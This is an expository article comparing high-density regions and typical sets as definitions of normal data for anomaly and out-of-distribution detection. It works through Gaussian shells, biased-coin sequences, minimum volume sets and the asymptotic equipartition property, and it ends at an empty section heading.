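# High-density regions and typical sets as definitions of normal data

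## Density, probability and volume in high dimensions

High-density regions and typical sets are two ways of defining which inputs count as normal for a given collection of data. A bank might use such a definition to check whether a card payment resembles a customer's earlier ones, and the makers of a medical image classifier might use one to have it decline images unlike any in its training set. A common approach is to fit a probability distribution to the existing examples and use it to score new inputs. People disagree about whether an input should score well for having a high probability density or for having a density close to what samples from the distribution usually have. The choice makes little practical difference for a single measurement such as height, but for an image, which is a list of thousands of numbers, the two definitions can give opposite answers.

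The image with the highest density under a distribution can look nothing like the distribution's samples. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) consider a Gaussian distribution over images (the bell curve, extended to many dimensions) centred on a picture in which every pixel is mid-grey, with value 128. This grey picture has the highest density, but the samples all look like static because each pixel differs from 128 by its own random amount. Similarly, the average of many real photographs is a greyish blur that looks like none of them.

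The puzzle comes from confusing probability density with probability mass. Density is probability per unit of volume at a point. Mass is the probability that a sample falls in a region, which equals density multiplied by volume (or, where the density varies, the sum of those products over many small pieces). A city centre can have more residents per square kilometre than anywhere around it while nearly everyone lives in the suburbs, because the suburbs cover much more ground. The grey picture, like the city centre, is where density is highest, and statisticians call such a point the mode.

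Densities of images are extremely large or small numbers, so people use their logarithm, called the log-likelihood. The negative log-likelihood, or surprise, is large for inputs with low density. The entropy of a distribution is the average surprise of its samples. It is therefore the surprise to expect from an ordinary sample, but an input can have a surprise far below it.

With discrete data, the number of outcomes takes the place of volume. In a 2017 case study for Stan, a software package for Bayesian statistics, Bob Carpenter considers 100 trials that each succeed with probability 0.8. The most probable single sequence is 100 successes, with a probability of about 2 in 10^10. Any particular sequence with 80 successes and 20 failures is about 10^12 times less probable, but there are more than 10^20 such sequences, and together they have a probability of about a tenth. Carpenter calculates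 that 99.9999 per cent of runs of 100 trials give between 59 and 97 successes, a range that excludes the most probable sequence.

### The shell of a Gaussian

For the Gaussian, the whole calculation can be done by hand. A point drawn from the standard Gaussian in d dimensions has d independent coordinates x₁, …, x_d, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at a point is proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r is its distance from the centre, so the density falls in every direction from the centre.

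r² is the sum x₁² + … + x_d². Each term has mean 1 and variance 2, and the terms are independent, so the sum has mean d and variance 2d. Its distribution is the chi-squared with d degrees of freedom. Most samples therefore have an r² within a few multiples of √(2d) of d, which puts r near √d. A change of √(2d) in r² amounts to a change of about √(2d) / (2√d) = 1/√2 in r, so the standard deviation of the distance r is about 0.7, regardless of d. The exact figure is 0.60 in one dimension and 0.66 in two, and it approaches 0.71 as d grows. Samples therefore lie further from the centre in higher dimensions, but the shell that holds them hardly thickens.

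Samples are missing from the centre because there is so little volume there. The shell between r and r + Δr has a volume proportional to r^(d−1)·Δr. Multiply that by the density, and the probability of landing at distance r is proportional to

r^(d−1) · exp(−r²/2).

The first factor grows with r and the second shrinks. Their product peaks at r = √(d−1), where the derivative of its logarithm, (d−1)/r − r, is zero. In one dimension the first factor is constant, so the distance follows half a bell curve with its peak at 0. Most people's intuition is based on this case. Dieleman's *typicality addendum* (2020) shows how the peak moves outwards as the number of dimensions increases.

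At d = 100, the density in a thin shell at radius 10 is about 2 × 10^16 times lower than in a shell of the same thickness at radius 5, but the volume is 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29, times greater. The outer shell therefore holds about 3 × 10^13 times as much probability. Solid objects in three dimensions are a poor guide here, because in 100 dimensions 63 per cent of a ball's volume lies in the outermost hundredth of its radius. In Carpenter's simulations for Stan, the largest ball that fits inside a cube fills about half of the cube in three dimensions and 0.2 per cent of it in ten.

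The table below shows four cases. The last, 3,072, is the number of values in a 32×32-pixel colour image, the format of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers).

| Dimensions d | Peak of the distance, √(d−1) | Density at the mode ÷ density at distance √d | Chance of landing within half of √d | Mode's log-likelihood above the average, in standard deviations |
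|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 38% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 22% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 9.95 | 5 × 10^21 | about 1 in 10^15 | 7.1 |
| 3,072 | 55.4 | about 10^667 | below 1 in 10^424 | 39.2 |

In one or two dimensions nothing odd happens. The mode is a little denser than a usual sample, and plenty of samples land close to it. At d = 100 the mode is denser than a usual sample by a factor of e^50, and yet the chance of getting even halfway to it is about 1 in 10^15. (A Chernoff bound, which one can check on a pocket calculator, puts that chance below 2 in 10^14.)

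The last column matters most for what follows because it is in terms of log-likelihood, the quantity a detector has to work with. The log-likelihood is a constant minus r²/2. Since r² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), the log-likelihoods of samples average d/2 below the mode's, with a standard deviation of √(d/2). The mode is therefore √(d/2) standard deviations above the average, which is 39 at d = 3,072. An input 39 standard deviations below the average would clearly be anomalous. The grey picture is equally far above the average, but a rule that rejects only low values gives it the highest possible score.

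The gap in log density between the mode and typical samples also appears in far fewer dimensions than images have. Carpenter drew 10,000 samples from a standard Gaussian at each of fifteen dimensions from 1 to 256. In 16 dimensions, the middle 99 per cent of the samples' log densities reached no higher than −17.4, compared with −14.7 at the mode. In 256 dimensions, they ranged from −395 to −336, compared with −235 at the mode. The same holds for Gaussians with correlated or unequally spread coordinates, provided none of the coordinates is redundant, because stretching and rotating such a Gaussian into the standard one doesn't change the gap in log-likelihood between the mode and a sample. Data that are not Gaussian may behave differently.

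### The average man

Body measurements show a similar effect. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) looked for an average man among 4,063 flying personnel from the United States Air Force's 1950 body survey. He chose ten measurements useful in designing clothing, and said that measurements for cockpit layout would have given much the same result. He counted a man as average on a measurement if he was within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, or slightly more because of rounding to whole centimetres. On most single measurements, between 25% and 30% of the men were average.

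Daniels then applied the ten bands one after another. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average stature. Of these, 302 also had an average chest circumference, 143 of whom had an average sleeve length. Adding crotch height and torso circumference reduced the number to 73 and then 28. After hips, neck, waist and thigh, the count was 12, 6, 3 and 2, and neither of the last two men had an average crotch length. Daniels also checked one of those two on 100 measurements. The man was in the middle 40 per cent of the population on 62 of them, below it on 29 and above it on 9.

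*Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (Vowels, 2022) connects this result with the shell at distance √d, but wrongly gives the band as 30 per cent of the average. Daniels's band for stature was four centimetres wide. A band extending 30 per cent of the mean stature in either direction would reach more than half a metre each way and include practically everyone.

If the ten measurements were independent, multiplying the shares that Daniels lists for each of them would give an expected number of about 0.05 men left after nine steps and 0.01 after ten. In fact, two men were left after nine. Big men tend to be big all over, so the ten measurements vary in fewer than ten independent ways. The middle of the distribution is therefore less empty than the simple multiplication suggests, though still very nearly empty.

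If the measurements are roughly Gaussian, density is still highest at the average, so a box of the same size centred anywhere else would be expected to contain fewer men. In ten dimensions, a box that small contains almost nobody, wherever it is placed. Vowels argues that a person close to the average on every measurement should count as an outlier. Carpenter similarly writes that the average member of a population is an outlier, since it is unusual for so many features to be so close to average at once. Both are right that such a person would be rare, but so would a person close to any other exact combination of ten measurements. It would take a further argument to show that someone close to average on every measurement is abnormal.

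### Models that give images a likelihood

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so researchers train deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn to produce samples like their training data. Four kinds of these models can also compute the likelihood of any input, exactly or approximately.

- A normalizing flow turns Gaussian noise into an image through a chain of reversible steps. Running the chain backwards gives the noise that corresponds to an image, and the image's density is the density of that noise, corrected for how much the steps stretch or squeeze volume.
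- An autoregressive model predicts each pixel or word from those before it. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to what actually came next yields the likelihood of the whole.
- A variational autoencoder decodes an image from a random vector, usually much shorter than the image. An exact likelihood would require an integral over every vector that might have produced the image, so people make do with an estimate or a lower bound.
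- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from an image a little at a time. Its likelihood also comes as a bound, or else from a numerical integration along the path from image to noise.

Generative adversarial networks, another well-known family, drop out of the discussion because, as Nalisnick and colleagues note, their likelihood is difficult even to approximate.

Such a model can be used for out-of-distribution detection, the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data. A common method rejects any input whose density falls below a threshold. Nalisnick and colleagues trace this method to several papers from the 1990s, including one by Christopher Bishop from 1994, and observe that methods of this kind do not reject inputs with abnormally high density. As a result, they can fail on images. Glow, a normalizing flow, assigns a higher likelihood to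 house numbers from SVHN than to the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on, although its own samples never look like house numbers. This resembles the case of the grey picture, at least on the surface, but whether the cause is the same is disputed.

Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of foreign inputs that the detector catches against the share of normal inputs that it wrongly rejects, as the threshold varies. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC falls below 0.5 when a detector tends to rate normal inputs as more suspicious than foreign ones, as a plain likelihood threshold does when the foreign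 images tend to get the higher likelihoods.

Two candidate definitions of normal data differ in the quantity they threshold. Under the high-density definition, an input is normal if its density exceeds a threshold. The normal region is then a minimum volume set, the smallest region that contains a given share of the probability. Under the typical-set definition, an input is normal if its negative log-likelihood is close to the entropy. By the asymptotic equipartition property, nearly all long sequences of independent draws meet this condition.

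## The case for high-density regions

Supporters of the high-density definition fit a density p to the training examples, choose a threshold t, and accept an input x only if p(x) ≥ t. Any other input counts as novel. Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* is an early source of this rule. Bishop was concerned that industrial users could not be sure a trained neural network would stay reliable in routine use, since its input might differ from its training data. He described a way to measure an input's novelty and compared it with the reliability of the network's output, using a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines.

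Other early users had similar concerns about patients and machines. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, modelled the normal states of a system as a mixture of Gaussians and used a threshold to detect epileptic seizures in medical recordings. Tarassenko, Nairac and colleagues, in *Novelty detection in jet engines*, took a similar approach to engine vibrations and called the density of the training data the best statistical description of normality.

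*Anomaly detection using surprisals* (Hyndman and Frazier, 2026) is a recent statement of this position. It defines an anomaly as an observation with unusually low probability under a model, and scores each observation by the probability of a surprise at least as large as its own. An observation is anomalous if this score is at most α, a false-alarm rate that the user chooses. Only a large surprise can count against an observation, so even an extremely small one is taken as a sign that the observation is normal.

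### The smallest region

The main mathematical argument for the rule is that it gives the smallest possible normal region. To enclose nine tenths of a city's residents in the smallest area, you would add the most crowded block first, then the next most crowded, and stop at nine tenths. Doing the same with a probability distribution gives a high-density region.

Rob Hyndman (1996) defined the 100(1−α)% highest density region as {x : p(x) ≥ t}, where t is the largest constant for which the region has a probability of at least 1−α. Scrucca's *Highest Density Region (HDR) Levels*, part of a software package's documentation, restates this definition. Finding the region is therefore much like finding a level set (O'Neill, 2022), the statistical equivalent of a contour line on a map.

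Suppose that the set A = {x : p(x) ≥ t}, for some t > 0, has probability exactly 1−α. Then, by the theorem, every set B with probability at least 1−α has at least as much volume as A.

The proof compares A∖B, the part of A outside B, with B∖A, the part of B outside A.

1. B holds at least as much probability as A. Both contain the overlap, so P(A∖B) ≤ P(B∖A).
2. Everywhere in A∖B the density is at least t, so P(A∖B) ≥ t · vol(A∖B).
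3. Everywhere in B∖A the density is below t, so P(B∖A) ≤ t · vol(B∖A).
4. Together, t · vol(A∖B) ≤ P(A∖B) ≤ P(B∖A) ≤ t · vol(B∖A). Dividing by t gives vol(A∖B) ≤ vol(B∖A).
5. Adding the volume of the overlap to both sides gives vol(A) ≤ vol(B).

If B∖A has any volume, the inequality in step 3 is strict, so B is strictly larger than A. The smallest set is therefore unique, apart from differences of zero volume. The proof does not depend on the number of dimensions or the shape of the density.

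If the density equals the threshold throughout a region with some volume, including the whole region may give a probability above 1−α, while leaving it out gives less. Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, note that any minimum volume set must contain all points with density above the threshold and no points below it. The choice of points at the threshold is free. Nuñez Garcia, Kutalik and colleagues (2003), in *Level sets and minimum volume sets of probability density functions*, prove that level sets are minimum volume sets and work out when the converse holds.

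One can also look for the smallest set without first estimating a density. In 1997, Wolfgang Polonik studied a rule that chooses the smallest set in a given class that contains the required share of the training data. By Scott and Nowak's account, he proved that this converges on the right answer as the data grow, under some conditions on the distribution. Scott and Nowak give guarantees for finite samples from any distribution. They allow a small tolerance in the share of training data the set must contain. With high probability, the set they choose is then no larger than the smallest candidate that has the required probability, and its own probability falls short of the requirement by at most twice the tolerance. The tolerance needed depends on how rich the class of candidates is, much as in ordinary classification.

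### Anomalies from a uniform distribution

A small normal region A is desirable because anomalies are less likely to fall inside it and be missed. Suppose that anomalies are uniformly distributed over a large region of volume V that contains A. A detector that accepts everything in A then misses an anomaly with probability vol(A)/V. If normal data fall in A with probability 1−α, the detector's false-alarm rate is α, so choosing the smallest such set minimizes the probability of missing an anomaly at that false-alarm rate.

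Suppose normal inputs have density p and anomalies have density q. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result about deciding between two known distributions, the test that catches the most anomalies at a given false-alarm rate accepts an input x when p(x)/q(x) is high enough. When q is uniform, the ratio is proportional to p, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on p. Scott and Nowak describe minimum volume sets as the acceptance regions of the most powerful test against the measure of volume.

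Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the common description of anomalies as "not concentrated". To say how concentrated the data are, one needs something to compare them with, so they define the density h of normal data relative to a reference distribution. They then turn anomaly detection into classification. Suppose that a stream of inputs contains ρ anomalies, drawn from the reference distribution, for every normal input. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input at x is normal is

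h(x) / (h(x) + ρ),

which is above one half exactly when h(x) > ρ. The best classifier for this stream is therefore a density threshold. The threshold stands for how common anomalies are, and the reference distribution for where they occur. If one input in a hundred is an anomaly, ρ is 1/99.

This result is useful in practice because a test set gives a good estimate of the classification error, whereas nobody can directly measure how far an estimated region is from the true one, which is unknown. The result also justifies the old method of generating artificial anomalies and training a classifier to tell them from the real data. *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2006) examines this two-class method among others.

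The definition also makes the choice of reference measure explicit. Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly assume a uniform reference. They think this may be reasonable without further knowledge, but that other references are sometimes more appropriate.

For images, the uniform reference is rather odd, because a 32×32 colour image drawn uniformly at random is coloured static. With the true density of the training photographs, the high-density rule would be the best possible test for telling those photographs from static. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the rule is also best for telling photographs of animals from photographs of house numbers. The lemma shows that the best test for that uses the ratio p/q, where q is the density of house numbers. A threshold on p alone can do badly, as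 Glow's likelihoods suggest.

### A gap between two peaks

An advantage of thresholding density, rather than distance from the centre, is that it can find anomalies in the middle of the data. The simplest example is an equal mixture of two bell curves, both with standard deviation 1, one centred at 0 and the other at 4. Hyndman's *Plot HDRs with confidence intervals*, another page of software documentation, uses this mixture. Its density is

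p(x) = ½φ(x) + ½φ(x − 4),

where φ is the standard bell curve. The density is about 0.200 at each peak and 0.054 at the midpoint, x = 2. Solving numerically for the threshold gives these regions:

| False-alarm rate α | Threshold t | Normal region | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.159 | −0.67 to 0.68, and 3.32 to 4.67 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 0.062 | −1.53 to 1.68, and 2.32 to 5.53 | 6.4 |
| 5% | 0.052 | −1.64 to 5.64 | 7.3 |

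At α = 10 per cent, the region has two pieces. The gap between them contains 3.7 per cent of samples, and the two outer tails contain 6.3 per cent. As α falls, the threshold falls and the pieces grow until they meet, when the region holds 94.7 per cent of the probability. The midpoint scores 0.053 on Hyndman and Frazier's scale, so it is an anomaly at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent but normal at 5 per cent.

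A more familiar 90 per cent interval cuts 5 per cent of samples from each end and runs from −1.28 to 5.28, a length of 6.6. It includes the midpoint but excludes −1.4, where samples are more common (the density is 0.075). The high-density region is only slightly shorter here because the two peaks overlap. If the second peak were at 10, the high-density region would still have a length of 6.6, but the interval with equal tails would be 12.6 long and most of it would be nearly empty. The midpoint would then be a clear anomaly, since fewer than one sample in a million would have a density as low.

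A test based on distance from the mean would wrongly rate the midpoint as the most normal point, because the mean of the mixture is 2 and the midpoint's distance from it is zero. Hyndman and Frazier note that distance and density give the same ranking when the density has a single peak and elliptical contours, but can differ when the data are skewed or have several peaks.

But the density rule helps only if the fitted density has the gap. A single Gaussian fitted to this mixture peaks at x = 2, so the rule makes the same mistake as the distance test. Hyndman and Frazier recommend computing the surprise under two or more plausible models and checking whether the models mostly agree on the most surprising observations. If they do, the ranking is unlikely to depend on the choice of model, though the models could share a mistake.

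### Setting the threshold

The user of a detector chooses one easily understood number, the share of normal inputs that the detector may reject. Scott and Nowak prefer choosing this share to choosing a density level, because a density level depends on the units. The density of people's heights is 100 times larger when measured per metre than per centimetre, but the shortest interval that contains 90 per cent of heights is the same in both units. In *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000) also have the user specify the probability of falling outside the region, and their method then looks for a simple region that satisfies it.

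Normal examples that the model has not trained on are enough to set the threshold. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the densities that the model assigns to n such examples. If no two densities are equal, the chance that a new normal input scores below the threshold is k/(n+1), because the new input is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 999 examples and k = 10, the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent on average over repeated draws. This holds even if the fitted density is badly wrong, but the region is then larger than it needs to be and includes more anomalies.

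The false-alarm rate for any one set of examples will vary around that average. Hyndman and Frazier, who estimate the score from the observed surprises themselves, suggest having enough data to expect at least ten observations beyond the threshold. This requires 1,000 observations for a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and 10,000 for 0.1 per cent. With ten observations beyond the threshold, the estimated tail probability has a relative standard error of about 30 per cent. With less data, they recommend fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest surprises and extrapolating from it.

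The regions are also nested. Anything normal at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent is still normal at 5 per cent, so one can rank inputs before deciding how many to investigate. Scott and Kolaczyk (2007), in *Annotated Minimum Volume Sets for Nonparametric Anomaly Discovery*, link each observation to its own minimum volume set and use this to decide which to examine first. Hyndman's *weird* package for the statistical language R uses nested regions in a version of the box plot, with a dark area for half the observations and a lighter one for 99 per cent. Two clusters can appear as two separate dark areas, where an ordinary box plot would draw one box across both.

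This argument does not require the log-likelihoods of normal data to be close to one another. The theorem holds for data with one dimension or thousands, whether the surprises are spread widely or bunched tightly around the entropy. This matters for a general definition of normality because many data sets have few dimensions or mix very common examples with rarer ones.

Setting a false-alarm rate on held-out data is a weaker argument for density in particular, because the same procedure works for any score, including how far an input's surprise is from the entropy. Only the high-density region has the smallest volume, and that advantage depends on knowing the density well. According to *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025), the number of samples needed to estimate a density without assuming its form grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.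 Scott and Nowak avoid estimating the density, but their tree-based method has a similar problem. Its error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), so halving the error takes about 4 times as much data in two dimensions and about 1,000 times as much in ten. If the density varies along only some of the coordinates, they can replace d with the number of those coordinates. Images have thousands of coordinates, so estimating their density means relying on the assumptions about images built into a neural network.

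### The mode as a normal input

The high-density rule always accepts the mode, so its supporters need an answer to the case of the grey picture. They can reply that the picture's position does not set it apart from normal data. Along any direction, the samples of a standard Gaussian form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The mode is at zero, in the middle of the curve, and it typically differs from the samples in that direction by no more than they differ from one another.

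Distances support the same reply. In d dimensions, a sample is usually about √d standard deviations from the mode, while two independent samples are about √(2d) apart. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, those distances are about 55 and 78. The grey picture is therefore closer to a typical sample than another sample would be. Similarly, a man of average size on all ten of Daniels's measurements would have been rare but not hard to dress. If a detector is meant to find inputs that are far from anything in the training data, accepting the mode seems right.

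This is a defence of the mode only, and the mean may be somewhere else. In the mixture with peaks at 0 and 10, the mean is 5, where there is almost no density, so the rule rejects it. The blurred average of many photographs is also a mean, and it need not be near a mode.

 

The reply is correct about directions, but a direction is a weighted sum of pixel values, and people also notice other properties of images, such as graininess. One measure of graininess is the average squared difference between an image's pixels and mid-grey. For samples of the Gaussian with 3,072 values, this average has a standard deviation of only 2.6 per cent of its mean. For the grey picture, the average is zero, and anyone looking at the images would see the difference at once.

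The minimum volume theorem does not settle whether that difference should count, because it concerns a region's total probability and total volume, and does not imply that every point in the region resembles a sample. In high dimensions, the neighbourhood of the mode has so little probability and volume that including it or leaving it out barely changes the totals. Lowering the share of data that the region must hold doesn't help, because the region shrinks towards the points of highest density, and even one that holds just 1 per cent of the probability still contains the grey picture.

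## The case for typical sets

Supporters of the typical-set definition call an input normal if it resembles what the source of the data usually produces. They reject the grey picture because its density is far higher than a sample's would be. Their mathematics comes from the study of long messages. Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, showed that long sequences of symbols fall into two classes. One class has a total probability as small as one likes. In the other, every sequence has a surprise per symbol close to the entropy H. For most purposes, he concluded, one can treat the sequences of N symbols as though there were just 2^(HN) of them, each with probability 2^(−HN). (Surprise and entropy are in bits here, which means that the logarithms have base 2.)

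### A biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. Changing one toss in a sequence from heads to tails divides the sequence's probability by three, so 100 heads is 3^25 (about 8.5 × 10^11) times as probable as any one sequence with 75 heads.

| Heads | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Probability of this many heads |
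|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 × 10^−13 | 1 | 3.2 × 10^−13 |
| 90 | 5.4 × 10^−18 | 1.7 × 10^13 | 0.00009 |
| 75 | 3.8 × 10^−25 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 0.092 |
| 60 | 2.6 × 10^−32 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 0.0004 |
| 50 | 4.5 × 10^−37 | 1.0 × 10^29 | 0.00000004 |

The most probable sequence occurs in about 3 of every 10^13 runs, while about one run in eleven has exactly 75 heads, in some order.

The surprise of a head is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and that of a tail is 2 bits. The entropy per toss is the average of the two, weighted by how often they occur: 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits. The total surprise of 100 tosses therefore averages 81 bits, but that of 100 heads is only 41.5 bits.

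### The asymptotic equipartition property

Let x₁, …, x_n be independent draws from a distribution with entropy H. The (ε, n)-typical set contains every sequence whose probability lies between 2^(−n(H+ε)) and 2^(−n(H−ε)), which means the sequence's surprise per symbol is within ε of H.

Nearly all long sequences belong to this set because their surprise is a sum of many independent parts. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

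−(1/n) log₂ p(x₁, …, x_n) = (1/n) · [−log₂ p(x₁) − … − log₂ p(x_n)].

The right-hand side is an average of n independent numbers, each with mean H by the definition of entropy. By the weak law of large numbers, the probability that this average is close to H approaches 1 as n grows. This result is called the asymptotic equipartition property. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, summarize it as "Almost all events are almost equally surprising."

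They derive three properties of the typical set A:

1. When n is large enough, A has probability above 1−ε.
2. The members of A are nearly equally probable, in the sense that each has a surprise per symbol between H−ε and H+ε.
3. A has at most 2^(n(H+ε)) members and, when n is large enough, at least (1−ε) · 2^(n(H−ε)).

The third property follows from the other two. Each member has probability at least 2^(−n(H+ε)), and the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the set has at most 2^(n(H+ε)) members. Each member also has probability at most 2^(−n(H−ε)), and their total probability exceeds 1−ε, so the set has more than (1−ε)2^(n(H−ε)) members.

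For the coin with n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the typical sequences are those with 69 to 81 heads. Their total probability is 87 per cent, slightly below the 90 per cent guaranteed for large enough n, so 100 tosses is too few for this ε. At 1,000 tosses, fewer than one run in 100,000 falls outside the typical set.

Typical sequences are "nearly equally probable" only in terms of log probability per toss. A sequence with 81 heads is 3^12, or about 530,000, times as probable as one with 69, but their negative log probabilities per toss are similar, at 0.72 and 0.91 bits.

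The set nonetheless has only about 1.2 × 10^26 members, fewer than one in 10,000 of the 2^100 possible sequences. Weissman, Anemogiannis and colleagues (2018) write in *Asymptotic Equipartition Property* that virtually all sequences from a source fall in an exponentially small subset of the possible ones. A fair coin is an exception, since all its sequences are equally probable. Compression works because the typical set is so small. Cover and Thomas number the typical sequences and transmit the number, which takes about n(H+ε) bits. They transmit the rare remaining sequences in full. Long runs of the biased coin then need only a little more than 0.81 bits per toss on average.

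### Comparison with the smallest set

The previous section argued for high-density regions because they are the smallest regions that contain a given probability. The smallest set of sequences with a given total probability likewise includes the most probable sequences first. Shannon counted the sequences in this set and found that the logarithm of the count, divided by the sequence length, approaches H as the sequences get longer, for any total probability strictly between 0 and 1.

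The typical set is therefore not much larger than the smallest set, at least by this measure. Cover and Thomas outline a short proof. Let B be any set with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is less than one half. Since A has probability above 1−ε, the overlap of A and B has probability at least 1−ε−δ. Every sequence in the overlap belongs to A, so its probability is at most 2^(−n(H−ε)). It follows that B has at least

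(1−ε−δ) · 2^(n(H−ε))

members. A itself has at most 2^(n(H+ε)), and ε can be as small as one likes. Trîmbiţaş (2012), in *Asymptotic Equipartition Property*, puts the conclusion compactly: if δ and ε shrink to zero as n grows, both sets have size 2^(nH) to first order in the exponent.

This phrase means that the logarithm of the ratio of the sizes, divided by n, goes to zero. The ratio itself may still grow without limit. For 100 tosses of the biased coin, the typical set has 87 per cent of the probability. The smallest set with that much probability has about 3.1 × 10^25 members, roughly a quarter as many as the typical set. In bits per toss, the smallest set's size is 0.847 and the typical set's is 0.866. Nalisnick and colleagues accept that the typical set is not the smallest, and so not the most efficient for compression, but note that its size is of the same order.

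The sequence of 100 heads is in the smallest set but not in the typical set. This is also true of longer runs, because a sequence of only heads has a surprise of 0.415 bits per toss at any length. That is 0.396 bits below the entropy, so the sequence is outside the typical set for every ε smaller than 0.396.

### Strong typicality

The definition so far, known as weak typicality, depends only on a sequence's total probability. Yeung (2012), in *Weak Typicality*, introduces the subject with a fair coin and calls a sequence normal, or typical, if about half the tosses are heads. Weak typicality cannot make this distinction, because every sequence of 100 fair tosses has probability 2^(−100) and a surprise of exactly 1 bit per toss. All of these sequences, including 100 heads, are weakly typical.

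Strong typicality requires each symbol to appear about as often as its probability implies, which rules out 100 heads from a fair coin. It is stricter than weak typicality, which only requires the surprise per symbol to be close to the entropy. If symbol a makes up a share f(a) of the sequence, the surprise per symbol is the sum of f(a) · log₂(1/p(a)) over all symbols. When every f(a) is close to p(a), this sum is close to the entropy, so a strongly typical sequence is also weakly typical.

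The converse fails because errors in the frequencies can cancel out. Suppose a source produces the symbol a with probability 1/2, and b and c with probability 1/4 each, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. A sequence that is half a and half b, with no c, has a surprise of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 bits per symbol. This exactly matches the entropy, so the sequence meets the definition of weak typicality perfectly, although the chance of 100 symbols without a single c is about 3 in 10^13. For the biased coin, the two kinds of typicality nearly coincide, because the probability of a sequence determines how many heads it has.

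Even strong typicality ignores order. A sequence that alternates perfectly between heads and tails has the right frequencies for a fair coin, and one would have to count pairs of neighbouring tosses to notice the pattern. Whether a definition based on typicality counts data as normal therefore depends on which properties it checks. Generative models give each image a single likelihood, so tests on images usually check only for weak typicality.

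### From a sequence to a single image

The theorems are about long sequences, whereas a detector often has to judge one image. Nalisnick and colleagues apply the definition to a batch of images, treated as a sequence of independent draws. For a single image, they observe that if the density is a product over dimensions, the image's own coordinates can serve as the sequence:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_d).

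The typical-set definition treats an image with 3,072 values like a message of 3,072 symbols. For the standard Gaussian, the typical set is the shell at distance √d from the origin. In the mid-grey example, a picture's surprise depends only on its total squared difference from mid-grey, so weak typicality checks the graininess that the high-density rule ignores.

However, the weak test checks only the total squared difference. Moving one value of the grey picture 55 standard deviations from mid-grey raises that total to about 3,072, the same as for an average sample, so the picture becomes weakly typical. A strong version of the test would compare the distribution of all the values with a bell curve and would reject the picture.

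The values of neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent. The surprise is still a sum, with each term the surprise of one value given the values before it, but the law of large numbers for independent draws no longer applies. Shannon's condition for the average to converge when the terms are dependent is that the source is ergodic, which means roughly that every long sequence it produces has the same statistics, so averages along one sequence match averages over all sequences.

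Shannon proved the equipartition property for independent symbols and stated it for stationary ergodic sources. A stationary source has the same statistics at every position. According to Cover and Thomas, McMillan and Breiman proved the property for stationary ergodic sources with finitely many symbols, and others extended it to continuous values. For stationary ergodic sources, H is replaced by the entropy rate, which is the limit of the entropy of n symbols divided by n as n grows.

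Cover and Thomas calculate this rate for a king moving at random on a chessboard. The king has eight possible moves from most squares, five from an edge and three from a corner, so each move depends on the one before. The entropy rate is 0.92 × log₂ 8, or about 2.77 bits per move, so a typical walk of 100 moves has a surprise of about 277 bits. In the most probable long walks, the king shuttles between a corner and an adjacent edge square, because it has the fewest alternatives there. These walks have a surprise of only 1.95 bits per move, and anyone watching one would doubt that the king was moving at random.

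The definition can fail badly when a source is not ergodic. Shannon describes a mixed source, which uses one of several component sources, chosen at the start, for the whole sequence. Suppose someone picks a fair coin or the 75 per cent coin with equal chance and tosses it many times. The surprise per toss approaches 1 bit if the coin is fair and 0.811 bits if it is biased. The entropy rate is the average of the two, 0.906 bits. Hardly any long sequences produced this way have a surprise per toss within 0.05 bits of that average, so the typical set for this ε contains almost none of them. A collection of photographs might have the same problem if some showed plain skies and others dense foliage.

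Images and other measurements are often described by a density rather than a probability, and differential entropy then replaces entropy. Differential entropy is the average surprise under a density p, given by −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx. Volume replaces counts, so a typical set in n dimensions has a volume of about 2^(nh), where h is the differential entropy per dimension. Shannon showed that the smallest volume with a given probability grows at the same rate. For example, he described the high-probability region of white noise, a signal made of independent Gaussian values, as a sphere of radius √(nN), where N is the average power.

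Unlike ordinary entropy, differential entropy can be negative. A uniform distribution over an interval of length ½ has a density of 2 and a differential entropy of −1 bit. It also depends on the coordinates, as Shannon pointed out, because stretching an axis lowers the density.

The tolerance ε needs rescaling too. Nalisnick and colleagues apply it to an image's total surprise, without dividing by the number of dimensions. For the Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the surprise has a standard deviation of about 39 nats, so ε has to be around 78, or 0.026 per dimension, to accept about 95 per cent of samples.

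### Too probable to be normal

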